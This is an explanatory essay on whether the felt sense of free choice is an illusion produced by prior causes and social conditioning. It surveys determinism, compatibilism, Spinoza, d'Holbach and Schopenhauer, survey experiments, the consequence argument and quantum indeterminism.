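# Is the sense of choice an illusion produced by social conditioning and prior causes?

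## What is claimed when the sense of choice is called an illusion?

The sense of choice is the experience of deliberating and deciding. People who deliberate usually feel that more than one outcome is possible, that they settle which one comes about, and that the decision is theirs. Most take the feeling at face value. O'Connor (2019) writes in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?* that human beings are naturally disposed to believe that what they do is often "up to us". Illusionists hold that the feeling misrepresents how choices come about, and that earlier causes such as brain activity, genes, upbringing and culture produce both the choice and the feeling. (The same word names a separate theory that consciousness itself is an illusion.) The dispute is part of the older problem of free will. Neil Levy explains in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that by free will philosophers usually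 mean the control people need over their actions and decisions to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for them.

### Four parts of one experience

Suppose the daughter of two doctors has to choose a degree. She hesitates for weeks between medicine and history, talks to friends, and spends a day on a hospital ward. One evening she decides on medicine and sends the application.

Her sense of choice has four parts. Her conscious decision seems to start the act of applying (initiation). Until she decides, it seems to her that she could choose history instead, with things just as they are (openness). The choice seems to come from her, and not merely from the parents and schools that shaped her (authorship). The reasons she is aware of, a liking for biology and a wish to be useful, seem to be the ones that move her (insight).

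Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Suppose her brain had settled on medicine and begun to prepare the keystroke before she was conscious of deciding, a possibility that Benjamin Libet's experiment of the 1980s made famous. Initiation would then be false, but the brain process might still have drawn on her own values, responded to exactly the reasons she would give, and been able to go the other way. Or suppose she chose medicine mostly because she dreaded her mother's disappointment, without knowing it. Insight would then be false, but the dread would still be hers, and her decision could still have started the act, with either choice possible until the last moment.

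The sense of choice could be mistaken about authorship, that is, about whether a person's wishes are her own work. For example, parents might set out from their daughter's infancy to make her want to be a doctor, rewarding every sign of interest in medicine and ignoring her other interests. Her wish to be a doctor would then be more their work than hers, even if she knew that it moved her and could have chosen against it.

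Removing only openness takes a stranger example, of a kind Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a version by John Martin Fischer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on free will, a surgeon has secretly put a device in a man's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. He decides on Clinton by himself, so the device never intervenes. If the student had a similar device set for medicine, and chose medicine by herself, she could not have chosen history, although nothing interfered with her choice. Critics answer with a dilemma. If her early inclinations guarantee her decision, the example assumes determinism, and an opponent of determinism will deny that the choice was really her own. If they do not guarantee it, she could have chosen history. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether authorship can survive the loss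 of openness.

Kissel (2019), in *On Libertarianism as an Explanatory Hypothesis*, collected ten distinct "appearances of freedom" from the philosophical literature, including the experiences of being the source of one's choices, of having several courses available, and of choosing in view of one's reasons. Descartes appealed to an experience of freedom that anyone could have, but his critic Pierre Gassendi denied having it. Kissel argues that Gassendi may have lacked some of the ten experiences but is unlikely to have lacked all of them. Someone who calls "the feeling of free choice" an illusion likewise needs to specify which of these experiences they mean.

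### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, distinguishes it from predictability, since a deterministic world could be impossible to predict, and from fatalism, on which certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If determinism is true, the student's weeks of thought were among the causes of what she did, whereas fate would have made her a doctor whatever she thought. Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

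Hard determinists hold that determinism is true and that therefore nobody has free will. According to Gregg Caruso's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), the classic statement of this view dates from when Newtonian physics was dominant, and very few philosophers defend it today, largely because quantum mechanics put universal determinism in doubt. Ted Honderich, who still defends it, replies that even if particles behave randomly, ordinary cause and effect still governs choices and the electrochemistry of the brain.

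Hard incompatibilists hold that we lack free will whether or not determinism is true. Derk Pereboom, the leading advocate, argues that if a choice is determined, it results from factors beyond the chooser's control, and if prior events leave it to chance, the chooser does not settle it either.

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if it was determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two arguments they have to answer. The first is that determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, and the second is that it leaves nobody as the ultimate source of their actions.

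Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, hold that we have free will and that it requires some choices to be undetermined. Botham's *Libertarianism* defines the view as the claims that free will is incompatible with determinism and that someone actually acts freely. Libertarians disagree about what else a free choice needs. Some say that the person's reasons cause the choice without guaranteeing it, while others say that the person is a cause in addition to her reasons.

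Illusionism is independent of these positions. A compatibilist may think that choosing feels undetermined and that this feeling is wrong, but that the student is still free, while a hard incompatibilist may deny that she has free will but accept that her decision started the act and that she was right about her reasons.

### What makes an experience an illusion

When the student looks at a tree, her experience has causes in the light, the retina and the visual cortex, but that does not make the tree an illusion. She sees a tree partly because a tree is there. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, and this is an illusion because the stick is not as it looks. An experience can also be accurate but worthless as evidence. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right minute gets the time right, but the clock would have shown the same time at any other moment.

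Showing that the sense of choice has causes is not enough to show that it is an illusion. The experience must also either misrepresent something or arise in a way that has no connection with whether it is true. Only misrepresentation makes it false, but the lack of connection removes a reason to believe it.

Popular versions of illusionism often rest on the weak argument that the feeling of choice is false because it has causes. By the same reasoning, sight and memory would be illusions too. If determinism holds, the illusionist's own belief in determinism also has causes, so it would be false as well.

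The stronger argument is that we would have the feeling of choice whether or not it was true. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version, which Kissel cites, in which a spinning top that felt its own motion, but not what had set it spinning, would think itself free. If people are like the top, their feeling of freedom is no evidence that they are free. But this does not show that the student's choice was closed. For that, an illusionist needs separate evidence, such as evidence for determinism. The premise that we would have the feeling either way also needs support for each part of the experience. Experimenters can try to test whether the student would feel that her decision started the act even if it had not, by arranging cases in which the feeling does not match the fact. Nobody can compare a deterministic world with an indeterministic one, so for the feeling that her choice was open, the premise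 has to rest on a theory of where that feeling comes from.

Kissel replies to the example of the top that saying "it could be an illusion" only offers a rival explanation, which must compete with the simpler idea that we appear free because we are. Assuming libertarianism is coherent and compatible with science, he thinks it is currently the better explanation because it covers more of the ten appearances. He is right that the mere possibility of error doesn't settle the question. But a tree explains the sight of a tree only with the help of a theory of vision, and Kissel accepts that libertarians need a comparable theory of how people perceive their own choosing. That theory would have to explain how people perceive the absence of a determining cause, which would be an odd thing to perceive.

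### Spinoza, d'Holbach and Schopenhauer

Baruch Spinoza gave a more famous example than Hobbes's top in *Letter 62 (58) Spinoza to G. H. Schaller*, written in October 1674. He was replying to a critic who thought that anyone who denied being free to wish or not to wish to write would contradict his own consciousness. Spinoza imagined a stone that has been set in motion by an outside cause and, as it moves, can think and knows that it is striving to keep moving. The stone would believe itself completely free and suppose that it moved only because it wished to. Human freedom, he wrote, "consists solely in the fact, that men are conscious of their own desire" and ignorant of what determined it. He gave the examples of an infant who believes that it freely wants milk and a drunken man who believes that he freely says what he will regret when sober. Lander University's *The Reading Selection from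 The Ethics* contains the same explanation from Spinoza's main work, with the same two examples.

Spinoza granted that people are sometimes quite unconstrained, if "constrained" means acting against one's will. He denied only that anyone ever acts without necessity. Nobody forced the student, who would therefore be free of constraint in this sense but would still have acted from necessity.

But ignorance alone cannot produce the feeling, since people do not know what causes their hiccups and still do not feel that they hiccup freely. Spinoza needs the further claim that when people do not know where a desire came from, it seems to come only from themselves. His examples illustrate that claim more than they support it. He did suggest that the thought of something else easily overrules people's slighter desires, and that this gives them the impression that they are free in general. He also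 called the misconception innate in everyone, unlike those who think that society teaches people to feel free.

A century later, Baron d'Holbach's *The System of Nature* (1770) gave a much larger place to social conditioning, the shaping of wants, beliefs and habits by reward, punishment, example and custom. D'Holbach described a human life as a line that nature commands a person to draw, without ever swerving from it. He held that to deliberate is to feel opposed motives by turns until the strongest prevails. In his example, a man with a raging thirst wants to drink from a fountain but holds back when he is told that the water is poisoned. People take his restraint for freedom, but d'Holbach saw the same motive, self-preservation, at work before and after the warning. If the man drinks anyway, his thirst has again become the stronger motive.

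This account fits whatever the man does. If the only sign that a motive was strongest is that it won, no observation could contradict the claim that the strongest motive always wins. D'Holbach is more persuasive on where motives come from. His ambitious man asks how he could resist a passion for rank when everyone around him has always praised and envied it, and his miser has watched his fellow citizens honour the rich. D'Holbach calls education "the agriculture of the mind". The student, who grew up hearing medicine discussed over dinner, could make the ambitious man's speech almost word for word. His argument concerns whether she is the author of her choice, and she could still be right about her reasons for it.

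D'Holbach also thought that people feel free because the causes that move them are too many and too tangled to trace, and that anyone who examined his own actions for a while and looked for their true motives would find the feeling to be an illusion. The feeling seems harder to dispel than that. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free will*, the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of absolute responsibility that philosophical arguments leave untouched. This persistence doesn't prove that the conviction is true, since a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, but it does suggest that ignorance of causes is not the whole explanation.

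Schopenhauer's *Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1960 in English) won a Norwegian learned society's prize in 1839 for answering whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the human will. Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, sets out the answer with long quotations. A man standing in the street at six in the evening tells himself that he could take a walk, go to the theatre, or run out of the gate and never return, and that he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water that boasts that it could form high waves or boil away, and that it stays calm in the pond by its own free will. Water can do all these things, each when the right causes occur. The man is right that he can do what he wills, but when he looks inward he finds only his willing, and nothing that shows whether he could have willed something else, so self-consciousness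 cannot settle whether the will is free.

That step is a careful version of the stronger argument, and it rightly concludes only that the feeling of choice is not evidence for or against freedom. To show that the man could not have willed otherwise, Schopenhauer turned to the outer world, where he thought we could be certain, prior to all experience, that every event necessarily follows from a cause. Quantum mechanics has made that certainty hard to share.

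He also accepted part of the experience as true, namely the feeling of being the doer of one's deeds, and he attached responsibility to a person's character, from which the deeds necessarily follow. Janaway asks why this experience should be trusted about responsibility if it misleads people about causes. An illusionist who rejects only some parts of the sense of choice, or a defender who keeps only some, must justify the decision for each part separately, because different evidence could show each part to be false.

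| Part of the experience | How it seems to the student | Evidence that could show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Her conscious decision started the application | Brain recordings and reliable timing which show that the act was already under way before she decided |
| Openness | She could have chosen history as things stood | Evidence that the past and the laws of nature left her only one possible choice |
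| Authorship | The choice came from her, not merely from what shaped her | Evidence of how far genes, upbringing and circumstances settle such choices, plus an argument that a choice with that history is not her own |
| Insight | Her liking for biology and wish to be useful moved her | Experiments in which researchers know what moved people and compare it with the reasons people give |

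## Does choosing feel as if nothing settled it in advance?

While she hesitates, the student may feel only that nobody is stopping her from choosing history and that she will choose it if she comes to prefer it. Both could be true even if determinism holds and only one future is possible. Determinism would make her feeling an illusion only if she has the stronger feeling that she could choose history with her wishes, her thoughts and everything else exactly as they are.

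### What philosophers find when they look inward

Philosophers first tried to establish what people feel by examining themselves, and *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013) quotes several of their reports. C. A. Campbell, a Scottish libertarian, reported in 1951 that when he faced two open possibilities, he could not doubt that the choice between them lay with him, "here and now, quite absolutely". In 1984 John Searle predicted that readers who attended to their everyday actions would sense that they could be doing something else, "all other conditions remaining the same". He later called this experience "the gap". The student has reasons for choosing medicine, and they will explain her choice if she makes it, but she does not experience them as enough to bring it about, and she still has to make up her mind. By contrast, someone who looks at her own hand does not feel that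 what she sees is up to her. Even David Hume, a compatibilist, granted that people have an experience of this kind when they choose, though he called it false.

John Stuart Mill denied that anyone can feel able to choose otherwise. "Consciousness is not prophetic", he wrote in 1865, meaning that people are conscious of what they do and feel, but learn what they are able to do only by having done it or something like it. A student who chooses another subject therefore cannot feel an unused ability to choose history. Mill also thought that people who imagine having acted otherwise always imagine some difference beforehand. Someone who decides against a murder is conscious that he could have committed it only if his desire to do so had been stronger than his horror of it. Adolf Grünbaum made the same point in 1952 when he argued that the feeling shows that we acted on our strongest desire and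 could have acted differently if another motive had prevailed.

Mill's argument about abilities is good evidence that the feeling is unreliable, but it does not settle what the feeling is, because a person may seem to perceive something that nobody could perceive. Murder is also a convenient example for him, because most people could do it only if they were very different. But the student is torn, and she might well think that she could have chosen history that evening without liking it any better than she did.

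The opposite reports have a weakness too. The libertarian Timothy O'Connor wrote in 1995 that it does not ordinarily seem to him that his reasons cause him to act. But failing to notice a cause is different from noticing that there is none. O'Connor also claimed that it seems to him that he could have decided differently "in an unconditional sense". Only this stronger feeling would conflict with determinism, and Searle's gap may be only a failure to notice a sufficient cause.

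### Surveys of the experience

In *The Phenomenology of Free Will* (2004), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues proposed asking other people instead of relying on philosophers. In one pilot study, participants recalled or imagined a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", then picked the statement that best described what they meant. Most picked the answer that fits Mill's view, that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Fewer said they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same.

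Deery and colleagues think this question was badly put. It suggested the thought "I could have chosen otherwise" to people who may not have had it at the time, and it asked about past decisions, which they were no longer experiencing. Answers about difficult decisions can also be misleading. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, and someone like him might choose Mill's answer to express his commitment while still feeling that the decision was up to him.

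In three online studies, Deery and colleagues first presented people with a simple choice and asked whether it felt as if either option was available. Some people imagined steering a sled at a fork in a snowy path. Others imagined choosing, or actually chose, which charity would receive 50 cents from the researchers, or picked one of two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. About 92% agreed that they felt able to take either option or, in a version about a sled ride many years ago, that they could have gone the other way.

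Those who agreed then learned about determinism under the name "causal completeness". They read that everything that happens, including people's decisions, is fully caused by what happened before, and that if the whole past were replayed, Barack Obama would again pick Joe Biden as his running mate. Participants then answered test questions. Those who got them wrong received corrections, and those who failed again left the study. The rest rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a claim about what follows if causal completeness is true. In the sled study, the claim was that something was mistaken about how the decision had felt. In the other studies, it was that they could not really have chosen differently.

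| Choice | People who answered | Mean agreement (midpoint 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering a sled, imagined as long ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real donation | 37 | 5.78 |
| A tree charity or a children's cancer charity, real donation | 40 | 5.85 |
| Two buttons, one with a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
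| The same buttons, with a question about ignorance instead | 38 | 2.66 |

The mean was significantly above the midpoint in all six versions that asked about the ability to choose, so participants tended to think that their experience conflicted with determinism. Whether the choice between charities was real or had moral weight made no significant difference. The last row checks whether people agree with anything that follows the words "if causal completeness is true". These participants had agreed that they did not know which button carried the bonus, and most rejected the suggestion that, under determinism, they had known all along.

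Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued in 2011 that people who think determinism rules out free will usually misunderstand determinism. They take it to mean something closer to fatalism, in which earlier causes bypass a person's thoughts and wishes, so that these make no difference to what the person does.

Deery and colleagues designed their training to catch this mistake. They told participants that an earthquake had caused the eruption of Mount St Helens, and asked whether, under causal completeness, the volcano would have erupted that day without the earthquake. About a fifth wrongly said yes, but after an explanation most of them answered a similar question correctly, and fewer than 3% of all participants remained confused. In the version with imagined donations, people who had needed some correction agreed less strongly that their experience conflicted with determinism than people who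 had needed none (4.82 against 5.96). However, some of those who needed correction may have made the opposite mistake of reading determinism too weakly.

This answers much of the objection. But a person can understand that eruptions depend on earthquakes and still picture her own decision as something the past brings about without her involvement. In the training, participants also learned that Obama's choice "had to happen", which would make it hard for them to say that, under determinism, one could have chosen differently. Deery and colleagues point out that the sled study avoided this wording and still gave the same result, though its two means were the lowest of the six.

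Terry Horgan raises a doubt about the surveys that better wording would not remove. He thinks introspection can establish that options seem available, but not whether determinism would make that appearance false. To settle that, people have to reason about what would make the experience accurate, and they may get it wrong. Someone looking at a tomato can say that it looks red, but she cannot discover by looking harder whether it would still be as it looks if redness were only a way of reflecting light. Horgan thinks the participants reported their experience correctly but misinterpreted it, because it is compatible with determinism. If he is right about introspection, though, it cannot establish his own interpretation either, so he has to support that with a theory of what such experiences represent. The surveys are fairly good evidence that people think their sense of openness conflicts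 with determinism, but much weaker evidence that the experience itself does.

### Can a determinist deliberate?

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen argued that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that it is possible to do it. He imagined a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. The man can wonder which door will open, and can try one, but he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist facing a choice seems to be in the same position, since she believes that only one of her options is possible and does not know which. If she deliberates anyway, van Inwagen concluded, her behaviour shows that she also believes each option is possible, and so she contradicts herself.

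Suppose reading Spinoza has convinced the student of determinism. She believes the past ruled out one of the two degrees before she was born. Yet she spends the evening asking whether she would miss the archives more than the wards, which would be pointless if she did not think she could choose either. On van Inwagen's account, she must give up determinism, stop deliberating, or hold contradictory beliefs.

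Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom reply that deliberation requires much less. Kapitan holds that the options need only be open as far as the deliberator knows. The student does not know which degree she will choose, and nothing she takes as settled excludes either. Ignorance alone is not enough, because the man facing the doors is ignorant too. Pereboom therefore adds that deliberators must believe their deliberation will be effective. The student must believe that if she judged history best, she would normally choose it because of that judgement, and likewise for medicine. Nelkin similarly requires deliberators to believe that their deliberation will explain which option they take.

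The man in the room fails Pereboom's test because he believes that he would not get through the locked door if he chose it. The student has no such belief, and nothing would prevent her from writing history on the form if she came to prefer it. She does believe that the past determines which degree she will prefer, but her weighing of the degrees is part of how it does so. If she stopped weighing them because she thought the result was fixed anyway, she would be making the fatalist's mistake and might well choose worse.

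She would also stop deliberating if she became certain of the outcome. Suppose an old friend convinces her that she is sure to choose medicine in the end. She may still look for ways to justify the choice, but she is no longer trying to find out what to do, even though she has learned nothing about whether her choice is determined. Her deliberation depends on what she knows, as we would expect from Kapitan's reply. Van Inwagen could say that her certainty has destroyed her belief that she could choose history, but people are often certain that they won't do something they think they could do.

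So a determinist can deliberate without contradicting herself, but choosing may still feel more open than deliberation requires. The surveys by Deery and colleagues can't rule out the simpler account, in which the student feels only that she doesn't yet know what she will do and that her judgement will make the difference. They asked about not knowing which button would pay, rather than which one the person would press. Asking people whether determinism conflicts with not knowing their own next choice would come closer to testing that account.

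### Does the feeling survive disbelief?

If the feeling that our options are open is an illusion like a straight stick looking bent in water, people who stop believing in free will should still have it. Psychologists have tried many times to weaken people's belief in free will, but mostly to see how they would behave afterwards.

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known attempt in 2008. Scientific American's *Scientists say free will probably doesn't exist, but urge: "Don't stop believing!"* describes their first experiment, in which thirty students did twenty sums in their heads. Half had first read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that reduces a person's joys, memories and free will to the behaviour of nerve cells. Because of a supposed fault, the computer displayed each answer unless the student pressed the space bar, and those who had read Crick let the answers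 appear more often. In a second experiment, students marked their own tests and paid themselves for correct answers. Those who had read statements against free will paid themselves more. According to the British Psychological Society, they probably had not done better, because students whose answers the researchers marked scored lower, including a group that had read the same statements.

Later studies have not supported the finding. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla reported in 2015 that arguments against free will had no effect on cheating in their sample. Other psychologists then repeated the first experiment with 621 participants, some of whom read an easier text and filled in a more reliable questionnaire, and found no clear change in belief or cheating. In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues pooled 145 experiments,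 95 of them unpublished. On average, the manipulations lowered belief in free will by about 0.3 standard deviations. After allowing for small samples and publication bias, the researchers found little evidence that this changed anything else.

Even the change in belief may come partly from participants wanting to please the experimenter. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) reports three experiments. In the first two, people who read a text against free will still reported weaker belief in it the next day, and in the second, also a week later. In the third, the experimenters kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the reading, and the lasting effect disappeared.

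In Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026), Aaron Walton describes two other recent experiments, on blame, that he ran with Brock Bastian. In the first, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone, and in the second, 262 others wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. People who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more in the first experiment, and in the second they forgave the other person more and hated them less. They still held themselves or the other person responsible. The comparison group in the first experiment had read material in favour of free will, so it is unclear which text made the difference.

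Saul Smilansky thinks that people are better off with the illusion. He holds that libertarian free will does not exist, but that most people assume it does and their mistake supports things worth keeping, such as remorse, pride in achievement and a firm refusal to punish the innocent. He calls this view illusionism, though other illusionists may reject his claim that the illusion is valuable. The Uehiro Centre in Oxford noted on its blog that studies like the one on cheating seem to support him. The failed replications remove much of that support, and *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* (Crone and Levy, 2018) concludes from four studies that believers do not behave better. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026) reports a survey of 8,917 people in which stronger believers wanted harsher punishment for everyday wrongs.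 But *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which believers felt better in daily life. Smilansky's argument is only partly about behaviour, so someone could accept all these results and still agree with him that pride in an achievement loses something once a person thinks of it as luck. Even if he is right that believing in free will is useful, that is not evidence that the belief is true.

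Few of these results directly address whether choices still feel open to people who no longer believe in free will. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations leaves most people believing much as they did before. *Disassociating the Agent From the Self* (Seto and Hicks, 2016) came closer to measuring the experience of choosing. People whose belief in free will had been lowered felt that they knew their true selves less well, and felt less authentic while making moral decisions. If the effect is real, disbelief can weaken the sense of choice by reducing the feeling of authorship rather than the feeling that the choice is open.

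People who have rejected free will for years would be better subjects than students who have just read a page of Crick. In *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory*, St Quinton (2024) found that such sceptics considered their lives as meaningful as other people considered theirs. Disbelief therefore probably hasn't transformed their experience of making decisions, although a person could find life meaningful without feeling that her options were open.

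If the feeling does persist in sceptics, that would fit the comparison with the bent stick and the account of Kapitan and Pereboom equally well. A convinced hard determinist reading a menu does not know what she will order, and she expects to order whatever she decides on. Her determinism changes neither of these things. Her options could therefore go on seeming open without any illusion, unless she also feels that nothing has settled her choice.

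## If every choice has prior causes, could anyone have chosen otherwise?

A determinist can deliberate over a menu without contradicting herself, but that does not mean she could order anything other than what she ends up ordering. The best-known argument that she could not is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will*. Van Inwagen believes in free will and uses the argument against determinism. Hard determinists accept the argument but keep determinism and give up free will.

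Informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, the student's choice of medicine follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before humans existed. Neither of these is up to her, so on this argument her choice is not up to her either.

### The argument step by step

The informal version does not explain how a lack of control over the distant past becomes a lack of control over the present. To make the step explicit, van Inwagen introduced an operator, N, with two rules of inference. "N p" means "p, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p".

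- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then N p. For example, nobody has a choice about whether triangles have three sides.
- **Beta:** if N p, and N (if p then q), then N q. For example, nobody has a choice about whether the sun will burn out, or about whether the Earth will go dark if it does, so nobody has a choice about whether the Earth will go dark.

Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P the fact that the student chooses medicine. The box means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then".

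| Step | Claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P0 & L) → P) | Determinism: the past and the laws together guarantee her choice |
| 2 | □(P0 → (L → P)) | The same claim rearranged: given that past, if the laws hold, she chooses medicine |
| 3 | N(P0 → (L → P)) | Alpha, from step 2 |
| 4 | N P0 | Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Beta, from steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | N L | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
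| 7 | N P | Beta, from steps 5 and 6 |

P could be any truth at all, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody a choice about anything.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in beta. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) explains that they first used the two rules to derive a further principle: if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". They then imagined someone who could toss a coin but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of its not landing tails. But this person has a choice about whether it lands neither way, since a toss would make it land one way or the other. The derived principle is therefore false, and because alpha is hard to doubt, the fault lies in beta.

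The example depends on a view about untossed coins. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) proves that beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. On that theory, either the untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed or it would have landed tails, even if nobody can know which. If it would have landed heads, the person could have made it land heads by tossing it.

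Van Inwagen preferred to redefine "no choice". He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to act so that it might have been false. The fact that the coin does not land heads is not untouchable, because the coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so the counterexample no longer works. Hausmann argues that on this reading beta follows from the standard logic of statements about what would have happened if something else had. David Widerker suggested replacing beta with the rule that if nobody has a choice about p, and p logically guarantees q, then nobody has a choice about q. As *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* (2020) points out, this rule avoids McKay and Johnson's case and shortens the argument, but it faces similar counterexamples. Alexander Pruss combined the two repairs and showed that Widerker's rule is valid if "no choice" means "untouchable".

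Van Inwagen's repair makes the premises harder to accept. They now require that nobody could have done anything such that the past or the laws *might* have been different, rather than *would* have been different. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, shows that only one of the two premises needs the stronger wording. A compatibilist can therefore no longer dismiss the argument as a logical mistake, and has to say which premise is false or why the conclusion doesn't threaten compatibilism.

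### What compatibilists reply, and what they give up

An old compatibilist reply is that "she could have chosen history" means only that she would have chosen it if she had wanted to, which may be true even if determinism holds. But suppose a student can't bring herself to choose medicine because she has a horror of blood. It is still true that she would choose it if she wanted to, since wanting to would mean that the horror had gone.

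Kadri Vihvelin avoids this problem by treating the ability to choose as a bundle of dispositions, such as those to weigh reasons and to act on the result. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and determinism does not make it less fragile. Similarly, our student keeps the ability to choose history while she chooses medicine. Unlike a horror of blood, which can take away the ability to choose medicine, determinism removes no such ability.

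Incompatibilists answer that a general ability is not enough. A pianist on a desert island without a piano still has the ability to play, but it would be unfair to blame her for not playing. The student, however, had the form in front of her and nobody to stop her. The two sides disagree over whether a past that guarantees her choice is an obstacle like the missing piano. Vihvelin's account seems right about what people usually mean by "can", but she concedes that, given the exact past and the laws of nature, the student was never going to use her ability.

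David Lewis attacked the premise about the laws in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). If the past and the laws guaranteed that the student would choose medicine, then something in the past or the laws would have had to be different for her to choose history. Lewis thought that the distant past would have been the same, and that shortly before her choice there would have been a tiny exception to what is in fact a law, perhaps a few neurons firing when they otherwise would not have. To answer the objection that this gives her the power to work miracles, Lewis distinguished being able to break a law, for instance by throwing a stone faster than light, from being able to do something that would have happened only if a law had already been broken. Nobody has the first ability, which is why the premise sounds obvious. Lewis claimed only that the student has the second, and the argument that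 she could not have chosen otherwise succeeds only if she lacks that ability too.

Gustafsson objects that Lewis cannot simply place the exception before the choice. The distant past seems fixed simply because it is past, so the last moment before her choice should be fixed too. The exception would then have to be the choice itself, which would give her the power to break laws. Her character, thoughts and wishes would have been exactly the same up to that moment, so nothing about her could explain why she chose history, and her choice would look like chance. A follower of Lewis can reply with Mill's point that when we imagine someone choosing differently, we normally allow something to be different just before. This is a reasonable defence of an everyday meaning of "could", but it gives up the stronger claim that she could have chosen history with everything before the choice exactly as it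 was.

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List accepts that physics may be deterministic but denies that this leaves a person with only one option. Suppose a student is choosing between medicine and history. A psychological description of her covers her beliefs, wishes and plans, and countless arrangements of the particles in her brain would fit it. Some of them would lead to medicine and others to history, so her psychological state leaves both choices open even if each arrangement has only one future. List thinks these options are real, and not just a product of our ignorance of the particles, because people and their options appear only in the psychological description.

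But the particles in the student's brain were in one particular arrangement, and that arrangement guaranteed that she would choose medicine. An incompatibilist can therefore start the consequence argument from the physical facts, which she had no choice about, and still conclude that she had no choice about her decision. List must concede that the decision had only one physically possible outcome, so his reply depends on whether "could have" ever refers to physical possibility when people talk about choices. Participants in the surveys by Deery and colleagues apparently thought it did.

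In Frankfurt's example, the hidden device would have stopped the student from choosing history but never had to intervene. This example led some compatibilists to accept that determinism may leave her unable to choose otherwise but to deny that she needs this ability to be responsible.

The hard incompatibilist Derk Pereboom agrees with Frankfurt about alternatives, and he designed a case to avoid the critics' dilemma about whether early inclinations guarantee the decision. Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction illegally. He could decide against it only after paying a certain amount of attention to the moral reasons, and even then he might decide to cheat. A device in his brain will make him cheat if he pays that much attention. He never does, and he decides to cheat without the device's intervention. No early inclination guaranteed his decision, yet he could not have decided against cheating.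 Critics can say that Joe could at least have been more attentive. Pereboom replies that this option is irrelevant because Joe had no idea that paying attention would have cleared him of blame.

Pereboom's case is fairly strong evidence that blame does not require the ability to decide otherwise at that moment. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza similarly conclude from such cases that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise. They hold that it requires only "guidance control", meaning that the act comes from the person's own way of responding to reasons. Their reply concedes the most to the hard determinist, because the student would still be responsible even if the whole feeling of openness were an illusion.

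Under all four replies, it remains physically impossible in a deterministic world for her to choose history after exactly the same past. If the feeling of openness has the strong content that libertarians report, it is false in any deterministic world.

### Is determinism true?

Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for events such as the decay of a radioactive atom, and physicists disagree about what those probabilities mean. Suppose the student will choose history if a Geiger counter clicks in the next minute and medicine if it doesn't. According to collapse interpretations, the earlier state of the world doesn't determine whether the counter will click, so both futures are possible. According to David Bohm's interpretation, particles always have exact positions that determine when the atom decays, but nobody can know them precisely enough to predict it. According to the many-worlds interpretation,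 the universe as a whole also has only one possible future, but that future contains both results in separate branches, with a history student in one and a medical student in the other.

Bohm's theory and many-worlds agree with textbook quantum mechanics about what experimenters will observe. Some collapse theories predict slight differences, which physicists have looked for but not found. Physics therefore hasn't settled whether hard determinists are right about their main premise or libertarians are right to reject it.

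Another question is whether chance plays any part in ordinary decisions. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, argues that it enters the brain at the lowest level, through ion channels, the tiny gates in the walls of nerve cells that let charged particles in and out. Recordings from single channels show them opening and closing at irregular moments. Voltage and chemical signals change only the probability that a channel will open. In a large group of channels the irregularities partly cancel out, but when a cell is close to its firing threshold, a small fluctuation can decide whether it fires.

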